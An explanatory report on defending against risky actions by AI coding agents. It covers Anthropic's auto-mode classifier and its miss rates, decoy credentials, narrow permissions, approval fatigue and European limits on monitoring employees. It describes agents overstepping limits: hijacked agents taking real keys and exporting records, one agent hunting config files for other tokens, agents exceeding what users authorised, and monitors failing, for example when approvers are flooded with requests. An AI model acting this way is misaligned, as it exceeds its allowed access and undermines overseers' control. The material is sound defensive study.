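Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, an attacker has hijacked it, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. Its default rules block scanning credential stores for usable tokens, installing SSH keys or scheduled jobs that would preserve access, disabling logs, and changing the agent's own permissions.

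With such a rule, p is the probability of harm from any cause, which can be much higher than the probability of harm from an attack. In Fishbein's alert data, genuine exposures were more than 250 times as common as confirmed attacks, although a typical exposure presumably does less damage.

These rules also stop legitimate automation. A strict rule would block GStack's browser sessions and would have blocked the dashboard in Elastic's case even if the developer had asked for it. Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that was given only the agent's actions, without the user's requests. It missed fewer dangerous actions than the other versions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, and Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened.

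The released version of the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not web pages, files or Claude's explanations, any of which might lead it to allow something harmful. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude did more than the user had authorised. With so few real cases, the second rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

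Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a stricter category for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier should refuse these actions even when the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An endpoint rule could also block the command when the user runs it.

Companies will need some exceptions, and these should be narrow. For example, a company can let one automation account read one password store on one machine, so that other attempts still raise an alarm. If it exempts claude.exe everywhere, a hijacked Claude Code is exempt too.

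### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake password or access key that a defender leaves where an intruder might find it. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The idea is older than computer-use agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes earlier versions such as fake user accounts, artificial files and "honeywords", which are decoy passwords stored among real ones to expose someone who has stolen and cracked a password database.

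Ghifiardi tested decoys against small language models trying to export records from a mock service. At first, the service leaked a real key on a developer page, and the decoys were elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the model ignored them, took the real key and exported the records.

Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been and compared three versions of the service, using a smaller model:

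| Developer page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key prevented the thefts. The decoy added no measurable protection, but it revealed the attacker, which removing the page alone could not do.

A decoy can also catch a legitimate agent. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the developer page, used the decoy instead and lost its access. In a trial with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy but did not use it.

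Ordinary work can lead to the same mistake. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. An agent like this would probably read a decoy and might try it. An attempt would be worth knowing about even without an attacker, since the agent could just as easily have found a real key meant for another task. Opening a file that contains a decoy is weaker evidence than trying the decoy, because coding agents routinely search whole folders.

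Even an imperfect decoy could be very informative. Suppose attackers hijack 1 session in 10,000, 90% of hijacked agents use the decoy, and 1 in 1,000 other agents also use it. About 8% of the decoy's alarms would then be real attacks. The rest would be false, but 8% is still far above the 0.1% threshold for a shutdown in the earlier example.

Those rates are invented too, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents on employees' computers use decoys. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence, and responding with a limited, reversible measure, such as withdrawing access for 15 minutes.

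*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes a way to keep decoys from interfering with legitimate work. The program that runs the agent's tools holds the real credentials, while the model receives only decoys. A decoy in the model's answer indicates a leak. However, the prototype doesn't cover credentials that the model puts into its tool calls, another way an agent can send them out.

### Narrow permissions

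Limiting an agent to a few actions, as with the invoice agent described earlier, makes its misbehaviour easier to detect, because any attempt to do something else is worth investigating.

Narrow permissions also reduce L_miss. If an agent could reach only a test database, and the worst attack caused a loss of 10 units instead of 1,000, the threshold for restricting its credentials would rise from 0.01% to about 1%. The defender could then record an alarm with p = 0.07% without restricting the credentials. Shteinberg suggests finding the agents whose permissions most need narrowing by searching for those that approve their own actions under an account with access to production systems.

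Anthropic reports that, by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let it run some shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules.

Tight limits also take work to maintain. According to Anthropic, someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. Tight limits don't stop every unwanted action either. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. No experiment seems to have measured how far a detector's false-positive rate falls when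 a company narrows an agent's permissions.

### Approval fatigue

A defender who is unsure can ask the user, but people stop paying attention if the questions come too often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

In a controlled test, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so employees with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result.

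Many approval prompts don't give people enough information to decide well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

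Asking users fewer and better questions may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about design rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. But an approved plan doesn't guarantee that each later action will fit it. "Always allow" choices are riskier still because, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes, they silently widen what the user trusts.

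In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task and no false blocks. The approvers were simulated, though, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond. Even with limits on the number of prompts, attacks that flooded a simulated approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

### Monitoring employees

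Most of these measures involve monitoring employees' computers, which European law restricts. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employer would typically rely on its legitimate interest in security as its legal basis. Canale and Soulis explain that consent is a poor basis because employees are rarely free to refuse. When users acknowledge the notice their detector displays, this records that they received the information, not that they agreed.

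The employer must collect only what it needs, inform employees, and carry out an impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to their rights. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing the monitoring. Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026) reports that a German federal court decided organisations can't rely on legitimate interest without giving proper information.

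Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* reports that CNIL, the French authority, planned to consult on endpoint detection and response services in 2026. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) gives non-binding guidance on a close parallel, systems that filter employees' web traffic. These systems may decrypt private traffic to look for malware, much as some agent monitors read prompts to look for attacks.

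CNIL advises an impact assessment if at least two of four conditions apply: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people (which can include employees) and systematic monitoring. A company that reads every prompt would probably meet at least two. CNIL also advises against keeping decrypted content unless the system finds something malicious. By analogy, a company could scan prompts as they pass and keep only those from sessions that raise an alarm. But investigators would have no prompts from an attack that went unnoticed at the time, and Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old transcripts.

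Log retention creates a similar conflict. CNIL suggests keeping logs for six months to a year and requires companies to justify anything longer, while the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an incident can take up to 18 months to discover. No one seems to have measured how many attacks companies miss because of privacy limits.

Security teams should be especially careful with screenshots and keystrokes. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) describes a French company whose software captured employees' screens every 3 to 15 minutes and recorded when they stopped typing or moving the mouse. The French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €40,000. The company was measuring work rather than looking for attacks, but a security team that stored every screenshot a computer-use agent took could build a similar record of the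 agent's user.

Recording keystrokes and mouse movements might help an analyst tell an agent's actions from a person's, but IAPP's *WP29 releases extensive employee privacy guidance* reports that European regulators considered such tracking disproportionate even for checking remote workers' identities. Giving the agent its own account would make the tracking unnecessary.
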